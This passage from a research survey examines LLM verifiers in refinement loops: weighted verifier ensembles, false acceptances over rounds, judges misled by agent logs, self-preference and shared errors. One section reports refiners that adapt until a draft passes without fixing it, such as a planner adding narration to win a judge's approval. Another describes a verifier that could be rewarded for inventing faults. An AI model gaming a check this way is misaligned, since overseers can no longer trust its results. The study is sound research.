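A plain average of the verifiers' scores was barely better than taking the first answer, so having many verifiers wasn't enough. Weaver differs mainly in giving better verifiers more weight. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues learned weights from a full set of correct labels, the weighted combination beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. To set its weights, Weaver converts each score into an accept or reject vote, then estimates each verifier's error rates from how often every pair of verifiers agrees. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate the base rate and set thresholds.

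The calculation assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, given whether the answer is correct. That can't be quite right, given how MATH-500 answers fooled the judges in Iyengar's analysis. But Weaver can work without accurate probabilities because it only has to rank a correct answer above the wrong ones, which is easier than deciding whether to accept a single draft in a refinement loop.

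Weaver also depends on removing bad verifiers, and which ones are bad depends on the base rate of correct candidate answers. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, fewer than half of the candidates were correct, and removing verifiers that accepted almost everything raised accuracy from 52.0% to 69.7%. On MATH-500, where 78% of the candidates were correct, the same step lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.4%, while removing verifiers that rejected almost everything raised it to 93.4%. Lenient verifiers do the most harm when many candidates are wrong, as the precision formula would suggest.

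Adding more verifiers brought diminishing returns. In a test with up to 15, starting with the most accurate, the combination beat the best single verifier by at most 8.5 points. That is still a real gain, and Kohli's panels had nothing like it. One possible reason is that reward models trained for different purposes make more varied errors than general-purpose judges do. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point to the low average correlation between their verifiers' scores, about 0.03, as evidence of such diversity. It is ambiguous evidence. Two accurate verifiers should have correlated scores even if their errors are independent, because both should score correct answers higher. A correlation near zero may mean that many of the 33 verifiers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. (It isn't comparable with Kohli's 0.39, which is a correlation between errors.)

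The gain on science questions is also less certain than the average suggests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver scored 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, up from 42.9% for a first answer. Iyengar selected answers by the combined scores in Weaver's public data and got 86% to 93% on MATH-500, but only about 43% on GPQA. Selecting by a single judge's verdict did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%. Iyengar used at most 64 candidates per question instead of 100, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap from Weaver's reported 72.1%. The choice of which verifiers to remove might explain it, since Weaver's own result was 52.0% when none were removed.

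Weaver had trouble on AIMO, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, because few of the candidate answers were correct. For 72% of the problems, fewer than one in ten of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were right. For these problems, sampling more answers produces more correct ones but also more than nine times as many wrong ones, and Weaver selects a wrong answer if any of them gets the highest score.

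## What happens when a verifier judges revision after revision?

Several refinement loops lost accuracy or barely gained any when researchers measured them over repeated rounds. Some verifiers accepted wrong answers before the refiner could work on them, while others kept rejecting correct answers until the refiner replaced them with wrong ones. A 2026 loop for competition mathematics largely avoided both problems and gained more than 20 points.

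### Wrong answers that pass at the start

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a five-round loop in *Verification Mirage*, using six small open vision-language models and five datasets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, judged its own answer in a fresh context, and then answered again after seeing the verdict and explanation. Across 6,000 runs, mean accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. In 87.7% of the runs that began with a wrong answer, the model accepted a wrong answer at least once.

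On a single check, the models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. If all five checks had that error rate and were independent, more than 99% of wrong answers would have passed at least one. The real figure was lower, and most of it came from the start of the loop. Later rounds added only 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The models seem to have repeated their verdicts, accepting the same mistakes each time.

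As with GPT-3.5 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, false acceptances can't explain the fall in accuracy, so the models must also have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The next prompt asked the model for a "corrected answer" whatever the verdict, which probably made it more likely to change answers that had already passed.

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy, MirageCheck, which adds a test to every acceptance. The same model first answers the question again without access to the original answer. Suppose the original answer puts a mass in the left lung and the new one puts it in the right. In the Contrast step, the model receives both answers but not the image, and turns their disagreement into a neutral question, such as which lung contains the mass. In the Measure step, a fresh copy of the model receives the image and that question but neither answer, and records what it observes.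 In the Bind step, another fresh copy receives the observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer the observation supports. The system keeps the acceptance only if this copy picks the original answer.

With MirageCheck in the loop, the share of initially wrong runs with a false acceptance fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, a drop of about 1,600 runs. But accuracy rose only from 41.20% at the start to 41.27% at the end, a gain of about four correct answers out of 6,000.

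Accuracy rose so little because these models could rarely correct a rejected answer. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first attempt, the models corrected 125 of 1,503 errors, about 8%. At that rate, even a perfect verifier would add less than five points in one round. MirageCheck also rejected more correct answers. On one dataset, it cut the false positive rate from 72% to 40% but raised the false negative rate from 15% to 31%.

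MirageCheck still did better than the plain loop by 2.7 points, although nearly half of that difference came from two of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. It takes about nine model calls per answer, so Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts. In a matched comparison, the majority vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%.

In the medical loop, a wrong answer could still change after the verifier had accepted it, but when acceptance ends the loop, a wrong output accepted at the first check is never repaired. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, simulated a repair loop for 36 generated video clips, all of which lacked an event the prompt had asked for. In one, a woman picks up a mug but never drinks from it. A vision-language model judged each clip, and a planner chose how to repair the rejected ones, for up to four rounds.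 The main repair was to draw a new clip for the same prompt, and the new clip showed the event 85% of the time.

The smaller of two judges, Qwen3-VL-8B, accepted 72% of the failed clips before any repair. With a planner that always drew a new clip, the judge eventually accepted every clip, but only 28% showed the event. No planner could have done better, because a clip that passes the first check never reaches the planner. If every draft starts out wrong and the first-round false positive rate is *f*, the final share of correct drafts can't exceed 1 − *f*, or 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 here. If a share *p* starts out correct, the limit is 1 − (1 − *p*)*f*.

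Later rounds can only push a loop further below this limit, because the judge may also accept a failed replacement. At these rates, the formula for stopping at the first acceptance predicts 25%. The simulation reached 28%, a difference of about one clip.

### What the verifier reads besides the answer

The judge in this loop accepted so many failures because its input included the agent's log as well as the video. The log contained the plan and a note that the video tool had run successfully, neither of which is evidence that the woman drank. When the same judge received only the frames, it accepted 14% of the failures, and the loop reached 86% correct.

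The larger judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, did better with the plain log. It accepted 25% of the failed clips, and its loop ended with 75% of clips correct. Xu then added the 8B model's verdict on the clip to the log, as would happen in a system that runs a low-compute check early and a stronger one at the end. The larger judge's false positive rate rose to 69%, and the final share of correct clips fell to 31%. The two verifiers in sequence did much worse than the stronger one alone because the stronger one treated the weaker one's verdict as evidence.

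Xu estimates that a "pass" from the 8B model changed the larger judge's verdict on 92% of the failures that the judge would otherwise have rejected. This estimate uses the larger judge's 8% false positive rate with no log as the baseline. With the plain log, the larger judge accepted 25% of the failures, and using that baseline instead lowers the estimate to about 82%. The 8B model's verdict still had a large influence on the judge, even though the 8B model had just accepted most of the failures.

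Xu's solution is to show the judge only the evidence that can establish whether a requirement is met: frames for what happens in the video, and the log for what the agent did. With the larger judge, this brought the loop to 92% correct. With the smaller judge, it tripled the cost of repairs, because the planner had to replace clips that the judge had accepted before.

Telling a judge to ignore the log worked less well. In a separate test with a more explicit log, which recorded that an event check had passed, three open models accepted 78% to 90% of failed clips. When told to use only the frames, they accepted 41% to 63%, and with no extra text, they accepted at most 19%. The log had no effect on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5, but Xu tested them on only 67 and 26 clips, respectively, and not in a loop. The weakness may therefore be specific to the open models that many research systems use as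 judges.

### Correct answers that stay in the loop

Other verifiers make the opposite error. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a loop called Thought-ICS, in which a model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then judges the result. If it rejects the answer, it looks for the first faulty step and resumes its reasoning from that point. The experiments covered eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions.

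When the models checked their own work, the loop made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. At these rates, the loop lowers accuracy for any model that starts above about 36%.

The researchers also tried taking nine verdicts per round, with stricter and more lenient rules for sending an answer back:

| When the loop sends an answer back | False positive rate | False negative rate | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
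|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict rejects it | 31.7% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine verdicts rejects it | 5.4% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine reject it | 29.8% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine reject it | 65.3% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Under every rule, the share of correct answers that revision broke was larger than the share of wrong answers it fixed. The strictest rule sent nearly every wrong answer back for revision, but the loop fixed only 8.1% of them. A low repair rate therefore limited the gain, as it did with the medical images.

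The models recognised correct answers less often as a run went on. Part of this decline may be a selection effect, though the paper treats it as self-verification getting worse over time. Correct answers that a model easily recognises leave the loop at the first check. The correct answers still there after three or four rounds are mostly those the model tends to reject, so its false negative rate would rise even if its judgment of any particular answer never changed.

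How a run ended was a good guide to whether its revisions had helped:

| How the run ended | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepted the answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The verifier rejected it, but the model found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop ran out of rounds | 77.4% | 5.4% |

The researchers therefore added a safeguard: if the verifier accepts no answer by the end of a run, the system discards all the revisions and returns the first answer. This turned the loss into a small net gain at nearly every round, even though the verifier had not improved. The safeguard works because a long series of rejections from an unreliable verifier is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

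As with resampling, late acceptances are less trustworthy because easy cases are accepted first. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *FormalRx* how much the mix of correct and incorrect drafts matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier, also called FormalRx, to judge whether a Lean statement has the same meaning as the original problem in words, which a proof checker can't determine. They tested single verdicts, not a loop, but their two main test sets have nearly opposite proportions of correct and incorrect translations.

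Wang and colleagues report a precision of 0.93 on their own test set and 0.55 on ConsistencyCheck, a set of naturally occurring errors. Their figure is the share of *rejected* statements that were really wrong. Working back from their published scores gives the precision of acceptances, which is what matters for an answer that leaves the loop:

| | FormalRx's own test set | ConsistencyCheck |
|---|---|---|
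| Translations that are correct | 25% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 35% |
| False negative rate | 18% | 27% |
| Precision of acceptances | 63% | 81% |

The verifier made more errors of both kinds on ConsistencyCheck, but its acceptances were more reliable there because most of the translations were correct. In a loop, the share of correct translations among those still being judged usually falls. Suppose a loop starts with the ConsistencyCheck mix and error rates, and its refiner repairs 15% of the wrong translations and leaves the correct ones unchanged. If each verdict is independent of earlier ones, 81% of the translations accepted in the first round are correct, then 71% in the second, 61% in the third and 53% in the fourth, even though the verifier's error rates stay the same.

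### A loop that gains

The failed loops had verifiers that were often wrong, refiners that rarely repaired anything, or both. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved both the verifier and the refiner, and their loop raised mean accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%. They tested four models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI on 170 competition problems (680 attempts in total).

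Their system breaks a solution into claims and checks them one at a time, in their original order. For algebra, counting and similar work, the verifier can use mathematical software and Python. It stops at the first claim that fails, because later steps may depend on that claim. Another agent then summarises the evidence, and the refiner reworks the solution from the failed claim onward. This can happen up to three times, and if the loop reaches that limit, it returns the last revision unchecked.

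Some of the claims concern completeness. Suppose a problem asks for all the real roots of an equation, and the solution gives 2 and −1. Both satisfy the equation, so checking only the answers finds no error. But one step used *x*² = 4 and kept only the root 2. The claim that this step found every solution fails its check, which shows the refiner exactly what is missing.

Of the 680 first attempts, 393 were wrong and 287 correct. The loop fixed 152 of the wrong ones, or 38.7%, and made five of the correct ones wrong, or 1.7%. If both rates stayed the same, it would improve any model with initial accuracy below about 96%. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, had a net gain of 55 answers, compared with 147 for the new system.

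Access to software doesn't explain the whole difference, since ProgCo-Py, a rival method that also used feedback from Python, repaired 52 wrong answers. Finding the first error probably helped, because it gives the refiner a specific place to start and leaves the correct part of the solution alone. But the counts of repaired and damaged answers combine the effects of verdicts and revisions, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

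There are two reasons to discount the gain a little. On one DeepSeek model, the system used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 36,000 for Self-Refine. Zou and colleagues also counted a response with no readable answer as wrong, so some repairs may only have supplied a missing answer. Still, neither seems likely to explain 152 repairs against five losses.

Zou and colleagues prove that an accepted solution is correct and complete if the claims cover everything that matters and every check is reliable. Soundness then depends on checking single claims, which are easier to check than whole solutions but more numerous. When a solution has one false claim, the verifier has to catch it, but it accepts a correct solution only if it accepts every claim. With 20 claims and an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each, it would send back about 18% of correct solutions. Few answers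 were damaged, which suggests that the system rarely rejected correct solutions, or that its refiner usually preserved them when it did.

### When the refiner adapts to the verifier

The calculations so far treat a false positive as an accident, in which the refiner writes a wrong draft and the verifier happens to miss the mistake. But a refiner that sees the verdicts can make false positives more common, because each rejection rules out a draft whose faults the verifier can detect, and each critique identifies something to change. If the refiner can't find the right answer, it may delete the step the verifier objected to or make it vaguer, and the new draft may pass with the mistake still in it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, simply because the refiner keeps changing the draft until something passes.

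In Xu's simulation, one planner tried each available action and kept the result that the judge scored highest, with a penalty for cost. One action added narration based on the plan and changed nothing in the video. With the larger judge and the plain log, 11 of the 36 clips ended up accepted while still wrong, compared with nine for a planner that always drew a new clip. A difference of two clips is too small to measure the effect, but it illustrates how selecting for the judge's approval can take the place of fixing the clip.

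Even moderate adaptation could lower the ceiling substantially. In the earlier example with 40% of first drafts correct, a 15% repair rate and no false negatives, a constant false positive rate of 0.1 gave a ceiling of 74.5%. If the rate instead started at 0.1 and doubled every round until the verifier accepted everything, the ceiling would be about 57%. An evaluation on first drafts would give the same false positive rate in both cases. Detecting the difference would require measuring the rate on drafts from later rounds of the same loop.

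Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, use data of this kind to decide when a loop may safely stop. Their method needs a log of complete past runs in which a trusted but expensive check has labelled every proposal correct or wrong. In a new run, only the verifier's scores are available. The method compares the latest few scores with the scores of wrong proposals at the same round in past runs, and accepts a proposal only if its scores would be very unusual for a wrong one.

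The comparison produces an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal can therefore reach an e-value of 20 at most one time in 20. If the log contains *N* wrong proposals from that round, the e-value is

*E* = (*N* + 1)*L*(new) / [*L*(new) + the sum of *L* over the *N* logged wrong proposals].

Here *L* is an estimate of how much more likely a set of scores is for a correct proposal than for a wrong one. If the new proposal is wrong, it is another draw from the same group as the *N* logged ones. On average it then gets no more than an equal share of the total, so *E* averages at most 1. This bound holds even if *L* is a poor estimate, but a poor estimate will make the method miss more correct answers.

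The user chooses an error limit α, and the method divides it among the rounds. At any point where the loop might stop, up to a chosen number of acceptances, the expected share of accepted proposals that are wrong is at most α. For a loop that returns a single answer, this means at most a share α of runs will end by accepting a wrong one. The generator can respond to earlier verdicts within a run in any way, including studying every score and critique to search for weaknesses, as long as it also behaved that way in the logged runs.

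A run that accepts nothing counts as having no error, so the guarantee is weaker than a bound on precision. With α = 0.05, if only a fifth of runs accept an answer, up to a quarter of those answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee. A user who needs 95% of accepted answers to be correct would have to set α lower, and would need to estimate roughly how often the loop accepts an answer.

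The need for labelled data can also be a serious obstacle. Suppose a loop has ten rounds and divides α = 0.05 equally among them. To accept a proposal on its own, the method then needs an e-value of at least 1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 200. Since *E* can't exceed *N* + 1, the log must contain at least 199 wrong proposals from that round, and more in practice because scores rarely separate right from wrong perfectly. Hegazy and colleagues reduce this requirement by using a separate set of labelled runs to choose a less cautious division of α. Where labels are expensive, as in the protein-design problem they tested the method on, either set may be hard to collect.

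The main assumption is that the past runs and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. In practice, the runs must use the same generator, verifier and instructions on a similar mix of problems. Replacing the generator with a stronger model, or training it between runs on the verifier's verdicts, would break the assumption even if the verifier stayed the same. Someone would then have to collect new labels from the changed loop before the guarantee applied again.

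## Why do models accept their own mistakes, and do other models catch them?

When Zhang and colleagues replaced LLaMA's self-verifier with GPT-4, the share of wrong answers that passed fell from about 73% to 8%. GPT-4 was both stronger than LLaMA and a different model, and we can't tell from this experiment which of these caused the drop. If the verifier has to be stronger, the developer of the best available model can't get a better one, but if it only has to be different, a rival's model of equal strength would work.

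Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the verifier judges each answer by solving the problem itself and accepting the draft if the two answers match. Then the verifier's errors depend on which mistakes it shares with the generator:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, always gives the same answer | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70% |
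| Equally accurate model that shares half of the generator's mistakes | 15 of 30 | 15 of 70 | 79% |
| Stronger model, wrong on 10 problems, where it repeats the generator's mistakes | 10 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 88% |

A different verifier helps here even if it is no better at the task, but it also rejects correct answers to problems that it gets wrong. Real verifiers also read the draft's reasoning, so they can catch a mistake they would have made themselves, or accept a bad argument they would not have produced. The table leaves out a third possibility, that a model might be less critical of a text because it wrote it, even if it could have found the mistake in someone else's work.

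### Self, family and strangers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks cover mathematics, commonsense and academic questions, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The main comparison uses 21 models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek). Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from the other families.

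They score each pairing by its *verifier gain*, the verifier's precision minus the accuracy of the solver (the generator). If half of a solver's answers are correct, and 90% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 40 percentage points. For a single problem, resampling until the verifier accepts an answer can raise accuracy by at most this amount.

To test whether verifier gain predicts real improvement, Lu and colleagues ran resampling with all 144 solver-verifier pairings of 12 models. The solver kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer, up to a limit of ten attempts. If the verifier accepted none of them, the last answer counted. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, and more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

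A correlation shows that the measure ranks pairings well, but the measure may still overstate the improvement because Lu and colleagues calculate precision over a whole benchmark. When a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, accuracy after resampling can stay below that precision, as it did in Stroebl and colleagues' model.

Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and better solvers gained no more from it than weaker ones. Checking by another model in the same family gave slightly larger gains, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. Better solvers had higher false positive rates when checking their own answers or those from their own family, but slightly lower rates when checking answers from other families.

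Some of this would happen even if no verifier treated its own work differently. A solver that is 90% accurate can gain at most 10 points. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, verifier gain is 40 points for a solver that is right half of the time but only 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, while its average gain on other families includes solvers as weak as a one-billion-parameter Llama.

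False positive rates don't have this problem, so they are better evidence, but they also depend on how hard the mistakes are to catch. A strong model's few mistakes tend to be on hard problems, where any verifier would struggle, while many of a weak model's mistakes are easy to spot. The rise in false positives when strong models check themselves could therefore be partly because their mistakes are harder to catch.

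Lu and colleagues' similarity analysis tests the effect of differences between models more directly. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to measure how similar two models' solutions were. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across model families. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose across families, but showed no clear relationship with similarity within them. A second measure, based on how well each verifier predicted the solver's text, showed the same overall pattern.

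The comparison also treats some closely related models as different families, because the four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. This probably makes the benefit of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is. It seems likely that using a verifier from a different family helps, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

A different model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini accepted 15% of its own wrong answers, while gpt-oss-20b, from another company, accepted 44% of them.

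### Does self-checking improve as models grow?

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about strong models. They define the *generation-verification gap* as the accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier filters them, minus the accuracy before. They sampled 128 answers per problem on GSM8K and MATH and had each model judge its own answers. With some ways of asking for the judgment, the gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

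Song and colleagues found that the *relative* gap grew, but they found no similar trend in the absolute gap. The relative gap divides the improvement by the room left for improvement. A two-point improvement removes a fifth of the errors of a model that starts at 90% accuracy, but only a twenty-fifth of the errors of one that starts at 50%. Verifier gain is also an absolute difference, similar to the absolute gap, and neither paper finds on these measures that larger models gain more from checking themselves.

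Song and colleagues also tried every pairing of four Qwen2 models on GSM8K. These are the gains in percentage points when the verifier reasoned about each answer and then gave it a score:

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

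The table is good evidence that a verifier's capability matters on its own, because all four models belong to one family and the generator stays the same along each row. The 7B model's answers gained 2.0 points when it checked them itself and 5.3 when a larger model did, so a verifier can be much better than self-checking without coming from another family. When each model checks itself, as shown on the diagonal, the gain hardly changes between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters.

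The papers also studied different kinds of model. Song and colleagues used only base models, which are pre-trained but not trained further to follow instructions or reason. Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and found that post-training made models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking their own work. It also made them reject fewer correct answers and become better verifiers for other model families. The two results are therefore mostly compatible. It is still unclear whether stronger reasoning models remove a growing share of their remaining errors by checking themselves, because Lu and colleagues don't report a relative gain.

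Checking an answer to a factual question takes about the same knowledge as producing it. Song and colleagues found that having models filter their own answers improved accuracy by less than one point on a set of trivia questions. Sudoku solutions should be much easier to check than to find, but only the largest models benefited from filtering. On small Sudoku puzzles, it raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 26% and did almost nothing for the smaller Qwen2 models.

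Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model has already fixed the mistakes it can recognise, most of those left in its final answer are ones it is unable to recognise.

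The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence comes from four model families, and the two that check themselves most are also the most accurate, so they have less to gain for the reason given above. Writing "wait" also doesn't mean a model has checked anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites analyses in which most such checks had little effect on the final answer. If that is generally true, these checks can't already have provided much of the possible gain.

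### Mistakes that models share

A verifier is less likely to catch a generator's mistake if it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong options, models choosing at random would agree a third of the time, but real models agreed substantially more often. Two related Llama models, one of which can also read images, agreed 97% of the time.

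Models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more often, which supports choosing a verifier from another family. But more accurate models also agreed more often, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. So as models improve, a strong verifier from another company may share more of the generator's remaining mistakes. Kohli's panel of judges from seven families was worth only about two independent votes, which also suggests that models from different families share mistakes.

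These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. A verifier can share the generator's mistake only if it also gets the question wrong, which a more capable verifier does less often. Like the stronger model in the opening example, it could make fewer mistakes overall but still give the same wrong answer as the generator on nearly all the questions they both miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a measure that reflects both how often two models are wrong together and how often they then give the same answer.

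### Preference for a model's own text

If Qwen would make a certain algebra mistake, it may accept that mistake in Llama's draft as well as in its own. Self-preference is a different problem, in which a model judges a text more favourably because it wrote the text or would write something similar. Hiding the author or rewording the draft could reduce self-preference, but wouldn't help a model catch a mistake it would also make.

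Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate self-preference from inability to judge. Earlier studies had shown a judge its own wrong answer next to a better one and counted how often it preferred its own. The new test replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer just as often as its own, it isn't favouring itself.

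Across 37,448 comparisons, judges on average still showed about 90% of their apparent self-preference when their own wrong answer was replaced with another model's. On MATH problems, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answer 21% of the time and other models' wrong answers slightly more often. The result held when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. So most of the time, the judge seems to have chosen badly because it couldn't solve the problem.

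Some self-preference remained, mainly in larger models. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 54% of the time, 20 points more often than it chose a replacement, but this result comes from only 20 problems. The models were also choosing between two answers, whereas a verifier in a loop usually accepts or rejects a single draft.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested accept-or-reject verdicts with newer models. The judge models decided whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests, and the researchers ran the tests to check the verdicts. GPT-5's false positive rate was 20 times as high for its own programs as for those from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to or below 1 for several other judges.

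GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so its false positive rate on other models' programs was probably low, and dividing by a small number can produce a very large ratio. Its own mistakes may also have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty by grouping programs by how often the 12 judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio fell to about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, which is still large. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, the ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group but stayed at 4 or more in the two easiest.

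This is strong evidence that GPT-5 was a poor judge of its own faulty programs, but it doesn't show that self-preference was the reason. If GPT-5 overlooks a special case when it writes a program, it may overlook the same case when it predicts what the program will do. Testing GPT-5 on other models' programs *with the same bug* would show whether self-preference is the cause. Roytburg and colleagues ran this test on older models, but no one has run it on GPT-5.

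Other experiments suggest that authorship has at least some effect:

- *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced words in an answer with synonyms. This lowered a judge's preference for its own answer far more than it changed the same judge's verdicts on other models' answers, so a loss of quality can't explain the whole drop.
- Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models gave higher scores than humans did to text that the models found predictable, whoever had written it. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so what looks like a preference for its own text may be a preference for familiar text.
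- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges each placed their own medical answers an average of 1.22 ranks higher than the rest of the panel did. The panel's view isn't an objective standard, though, and a judge could honestly disagree with it.

Where an error appears in the conversation also affects whether a model corrects it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors placed in their own output, even though they corrected identical errors in text from a user. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), weren't trained for reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%. Adding a word such as "But" after the error made models more likely to correct it, which suggests they could often recognise the mistake but didn't start looking for it.

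Giving the draft to a fresh copy of the model, as many systems already do, can avoid much of this problem with little extra work. The copy may still make the same mistakes as the generator.

Pombal and colleagues ran one of the few studies that directly compare the effect of judges' capability with the effect of using different model families. On a benchmark of simple instructions such as "use no commas", a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. They attribute the improvement mainly to the accurate judges in the group, and less to the mix of families.

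### Training a model to check its own work

Lu and colleagues measured low gains in ordinary models prompted to give a verdict. Training can change how well a model checks itself, although training on correct and incorrect solutions wasn't enough for SCORE's self-verifiers.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek's researchers asked a proof generator to write a proof and assess it in one go. It tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers had trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for predicting the score. The verifier could therefore be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if it had invented the fault it reported.

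To close it, they trained a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the faults that the verifier reports exist and justify its score. When they added this judgment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. Better critiques should help a refiner, but these results don't show that the verifier accepted fewer wrong proofs.

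The researchers then trained the generator to assess its own proofs in the same way. About three quarters of its reward came from the quality of the proof and one quarter from the quality of its self-assessment, so it could earn some reward for a flawed proof by reporting the flaws. In the setting that used the most compute, the model refined a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 of its own checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Experts confirmed complete solutions to 20 of the 24 problems from three competitions. According to the paper, the model typically identified real faults in its proofs for problems it hadn't fully solved.

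That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate. Only four problems in those competitions were left without a complete solution. Even if the model had rejected its final proof for all four, a verifier that accepts half of all wrong proofs would also reject all four about once in 16 tries.

*Learning to Self-Verify* tested a simpler method on three Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. One version of each model trained on solving mathematics problems, and another trained only on judging whether its own solutions were correct. Training on solving didn't lead to matching improvements in self-verification, but training on judging improved both skills. The models trained on judging solved problems about as well as those trained on solving. For the 7B model, the averages over six benchmarks were 38.4% and 38.9%, and the version trained on judging used about a quarter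 as many tokens.

Verification improved more in the smaller model. On solutions by a different model, the 1.5B model's share of correct verdicts rose from 46% to 62%, while the 7B model's rose from 64% to 70%. Training on solving alone raised the 7B model's share to 69%. Adding the trained 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers to a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 points on a set of olympiad problems. The paper doesn't test a refinement loop.

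It also reports the accuracy of verdicts, not the false positive rate, so it is unclear how many of its own mistakes a trained model still accepts. The researchers left out any problem for which all of the model's sampled answers were wrong, because such problems were probably too hard to learn from. This is a concern because a model is most likely to be consistently wrong on these problems, and so to accept its own mistake.

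Wu and Raghunathan (2026) worked on those problems in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. Like SCORE, their method shows the model a correct solution while it looks for the mistake, but it trains the verifier this way instead of the refiner. One copy of the model has the reference solution and acts as the teacher. A second copy judges the draft without the solution, and training moves its predictions, word by word, towards the teacher's. Training also rewards the second copy for correct verdicts. After training, the verifier needs no reference solutions.

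One of their examples uses a sequence that begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, after which every term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The generator, Qwen3-8B, assumed that the sequence settles at the average of the first 2020 numbers and answered 1010. The untrained Qwen3-8B verifier accepted this. The trained one pointed out that the repeated averaging leads to a different limit. (It is 1347, because the later starting terms count towards more of the averages.)

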